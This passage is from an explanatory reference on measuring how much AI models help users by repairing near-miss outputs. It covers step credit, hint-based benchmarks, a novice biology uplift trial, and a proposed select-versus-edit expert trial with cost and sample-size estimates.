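A bigger problem is that the completed steps may be ones the user could already do. Suppose a charity's treasurer wants to build an online donation page. The job has ten steps, and she can do all of them except connecting the payment system and setting up the database. One model completes the eight steps she can do herself and scores 80%. Another completes only the two she can't do and scores 20%. She can finish the page with the second model but not with the first. Steps also differ in length, so 16 of 32 steps may take more or less than ten hours of a 20-hour job.

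Step credit can also make a model look less useful than it is, because a model that gets stuck early may never reach later steps that it could do. Mythos Preview failed AISI's other simulated exercise, which involves industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so AISI points out that the failure doesn't show the model is bad at the industrial part. A user who could get it past the obstacle might have seen it go much further.

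The count also depends on the test conditions. AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's performance kept improving as the budget increased up to that limit. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so they were easier to attack than many real ones.

The milestones that Shah and colleagues recommend would show more about repair if evaluators published which steps a model completed and also started the model at each later step, with the earlier steps already done. Evaluators could then compare the steps the model completed with a list of what the intended users can do.

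### How many hints does the model need?

An evaluation can also let an expert help the model past each obstacle and count the interventions it needs to finish. *EscapeBench* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2024) did this with room-escape puzzle games. A model received a hint whenever it went 50 actions without progress, so it eventually finished every game.

GPT-4o needed 10.3 hints per game on average, and human players needed 4.3. Qian and colleagues then added software that kept a list of unsolved problems and prompted the model to think about how it might use each tool. With this help, GPT-4o needed 5.0 hints. Current models would probably do much better than these 2024 results, but the improvement shows that a hint count measures a model together with its software.

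A simpler method is to test the model with and without guidance. *Cybench* (2024), a cybersecurity benchmark, reports scores for models working unguided and for models guided by subtasks. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 25 text adventure games, mostly from the 1980s, once without help and once with the games' official hint booklets. The booklets contain graded and often cryptic clues, not full solutions. Each score is the share of a game's checkpoints that the model reached, averaged across the games.

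| Model | Without clues | With clues | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 32.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 34.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 37.4 |
| Grok 3 mini | 22.4% | 32.2% | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2% | 23.8% | 8.6 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 mini scored almost the same without clues, but Gemini gained nearly four times as much from the booklets. An evaluation that tested the models only without clues would have missed this difference, which could matter a great deal to a user who knows something about the task. Each model played each game only once per condition, so small differences may be due to chance, but this one is large.

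Phan and colleagues gave the models every clue at the start, so their scores don't show how many clues a model needed. Counting clues would also be a flawed measure because hints vary so much in value. "Check your work" and "the sign in line 40 is wrong" would each count as one. People who write hints for a game also know the solution, but a user with an open problem doesn't. Lackenby's correction to the group theory proof would count as a single hint, though few people could have supplied it.

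Evaluators could reduce these problems by writing a series of hints for each task in advance, from vague to specific, and recording the vaguest one that works. For tasks with no known solution, they would have to rely on experts who don't know the answer either, and should record how long each expert takes to think of a hint.

Expert feedback is closer to what a real user would provide. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 322 simple jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, which employs the researchers. Experienced freelancers graded the models' outputs against a list of requirements and commented on each one. Each of the three models then used the comments to retry jobs it had failed, and succeeded on 18% to 23% of them.

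It isn't clear how much of this was due to the feedback, because Yi and colleagues don't report how often retries succeeded without it. GPT-5 completed 19.6% of all jobs on its first try and 19.0% of the failed jobs it retried with feedback. Jobs that a model has already failed are probably harder than average, so a second try without feedback would probably have succeeded less often than 19.6%.

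### How long does the repair take?

The most direct method is to give experts failed outputs and time how long they take to produce a correct result. The translation studies did something similar, but the available figures for code are mostly estimates. METR's reviewers, for example, judged how long a fix would take without making it.

The sample has to include the useless outputs. Suppose a task takes four hours by hand, and experts receive ten failed outputs. They repair five in one hour each and three in three hours each. They spend two hours on each of the other two before giving up and doing the task from scratch, which brings the total to six hours each. The average is 2.6 hours, so the repair ratio ρ is 2.6/4, or 0.65. An evaluator who counted only the successful repairs would get 0.44, and one who had first picked the five most promising outputs would get 0.25.

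The setup can also make repair look too easy. If the experts know that every output is wrong, they don't have to work out whether there is an error, so the set should include some correct outputs. The experts shouldn't see a reference solution, and someone else should check their results, because a quick repair may leave an error in place.

Evaluators can't fairly compare how long one expert takes to do the same task from scratch and from a draft, because the expert learns something from the first attempt that carries over to the second. Evaluators therefore need different people for the two conditions, or different tasks of similar difficulty. For people who couldn't do the task from scratch, there is no time to compare with, so evaluators can instead record how many finish from a draft within a time limit.

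Even an accurate measure of repair time leaves out the time spent on prompting and rejected drafts, so an evaluation of uplift has to start timing when the person receives the task.

### What did a large trial with novices find?

Trials that compare people who have a model with people who don't measure uplift directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups of about equal size. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Everyone worked alone on a series of laboratory tasks for eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

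The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three tasks in a core sequence, with no credit for partial completion. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with internet access only (6.6%). One more or one fewer completion in either group would have changed the comparison, so this result is compatible with a considerable benefit from the models or with none.

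Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed, about 19% without models and 40% with them. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. After the trial, they therefore pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have made success somewhat less likely, but they probably didn't make it much more than two and a half times as likely.

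Giving credit for individual steps produced a more favorable result. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher among people with models than among people without them. The models seem to have helped people start and get further, even though hardly anyone finished.

On one task, the models often gave wrong details. Novices with models requested their materials sooner than novices without models, but were about as likely to request the right ones. They seem to have lacked the experience to recognize and correct the models' mistakes, which a more experienced user might have done.

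Experts wouldn't necessarily gain more, since they also need less help. Skill with models also doesn't seem to have made up for a lack of laboratory experience. Participants who used the models more heavily did no better on the one task where Hong and colleagues could test this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a physical skill that is hard to explain in text.

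The models have changed too. Participants started with systems such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived only in the second half of the trial. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do. The estimate of 1.4 is a useful baseline for novices in 2025, but it can't establish how much an expert gains from a model released in 2026.

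The trial also doesn't separate selection from repair. Participants could follow a model's answer, correct it or ignore it, and the success rates combine all three.

### A trial that separates selection from repair

In a position paper cited by Yi and colleagues, Haupt and Brynjolfsson argue that evaluations should have people and AI systems solve tasks together. The design below is this reference's own proposal for applying that idea to near misses.

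The tasks should be harmless but resemble the work of concern in the skills they require and in how quickly errors become visible. They could include building a financial spreadsheet, debugging a program or proving a lemma. Before the trial, the model produces a fixed set of outputs for each task, so that everyone who uses the model sees the same outputs in the same order. Experts then work under one of three conditions:

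- **Unaided.** The expert does the task with their usual tools but no model.
- **Select only.** The expert can read and test the outputs one at a time, and either submits one unchanged or rejects them all.
- **Edit.** The expert sees the same outputs and may submit one unchanged, change it, combine several or start again.

An expert who rejects every output in the select-only condition shouldn't then do the task themselves, because they might use an idea from a rejected draft, which would count as repair. A colleague who hasn't seen the drafts would have to take over in the remaining time. To avoid paying a colleague, the evaluator can instead use the records of the unaided experts, which show how many had finished after any given time.

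Suppose the limit is two hours. Unaided experts finish 30% of the tasks in that time, and 27% within the first 100 minutes. Experts who can only select an AI output spend 20 minutes reading, submit a correct output for 7% of the tasks and reject all the outputs for the rest. An unaided colleague with the remaining 100 minutes would finish 27% of the rejected tasks, bringing the total to 7% + 0.93 × 27%, or about 32%. Experts who can edit the outputs finish 50% of the tasks.

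In this example, selection adds two percentage points, the difference between selecting and working unaided. Repair adds another 18, the difference between editing and selecting, for a total gain of 20 points over working unaided. The model is right on only 7% of tasks but helps experts a lot, and nearly all of that help comes from outputs that would score zero on an all-or-nothing test.

If experts who could edit the outputs did no better than those who could only select among them, the model's wrong outputs would have no measurable value for these people on these tasks. That would support the inability argument much better than a low score. The evaluator should also count the wrong results that experts submit as correct, since editing could increase both successes and undetected errors.

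Real users can also write their own prompts and ask a model to make the repairs. A fourth condition that gives users unrestricted access to the model would show how much this adds, but its result would again combine the effects of selection and repair.

### How many experts would it take, and which ones?

By a standard calculation, an evaluator needs about 120 attempts per condition, or 360 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 32% and 50% at the usual 5% significance level. If each expert does 12 different tasks, four in each condition, that takes 30 people. At two hours per attempt and the $150 an hour that METR paid developers in its first trial, the experts would cost up to $108,000, plus the cost of preparing tasks and grading results.

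Smaller effects take many more attempts to detect. If repair added five points instead of 18, the evaluator would need about 1,400 attempts per condition. These figures are based on treating all attempts as independent, although attempts by the same person or at the same task tend to have similar results. Giving each expert tasks in all three conditions helps, because a strong expert then raises all three success rates.

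The tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial were too hard. Participants attended 37 four-hour sessions on average, more than 22,000 hours in total, but only nine people completed the core sequence. A small pilot with unaided experts would help an evaluator find tasks that some but not all of them can finish. The pilot could still be wrong, as Hong and colleagues' was, so the evaluator should budget for replacing tasks.

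Later trials could be cheaper because the results from experts working without the model don't depend on which model is being tested. An evaluator could reuse those results with a newer model, provided that the tasks stay secret and the new experts are similar to the old ones.

Choosing which skilled users to test may be harder than paying them. Testing specialists could give the opposite result from testing generalists. An evaluator worried about misuse can't recruit the people who might do harm, and has to guess what they know. Shah and colleagues point out that a threshold such as "meaningfully" helping an amateur needs a precise definition before anyone can test it. The term "skilled user" needs one too.

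An evaluation should group participants by how well they do similar tasks unaided, since job titles are a poor guide to ability, and report each group's results separately. Testing three skill levels would roughly triple the cost. Some participants should also work in teams, because people can share the work of a repair.

Testing on harmless tasks also limits the conclusion, because even a large gain from repairing spreadsheets is weak evidence about work where every correction needs a new experiment.
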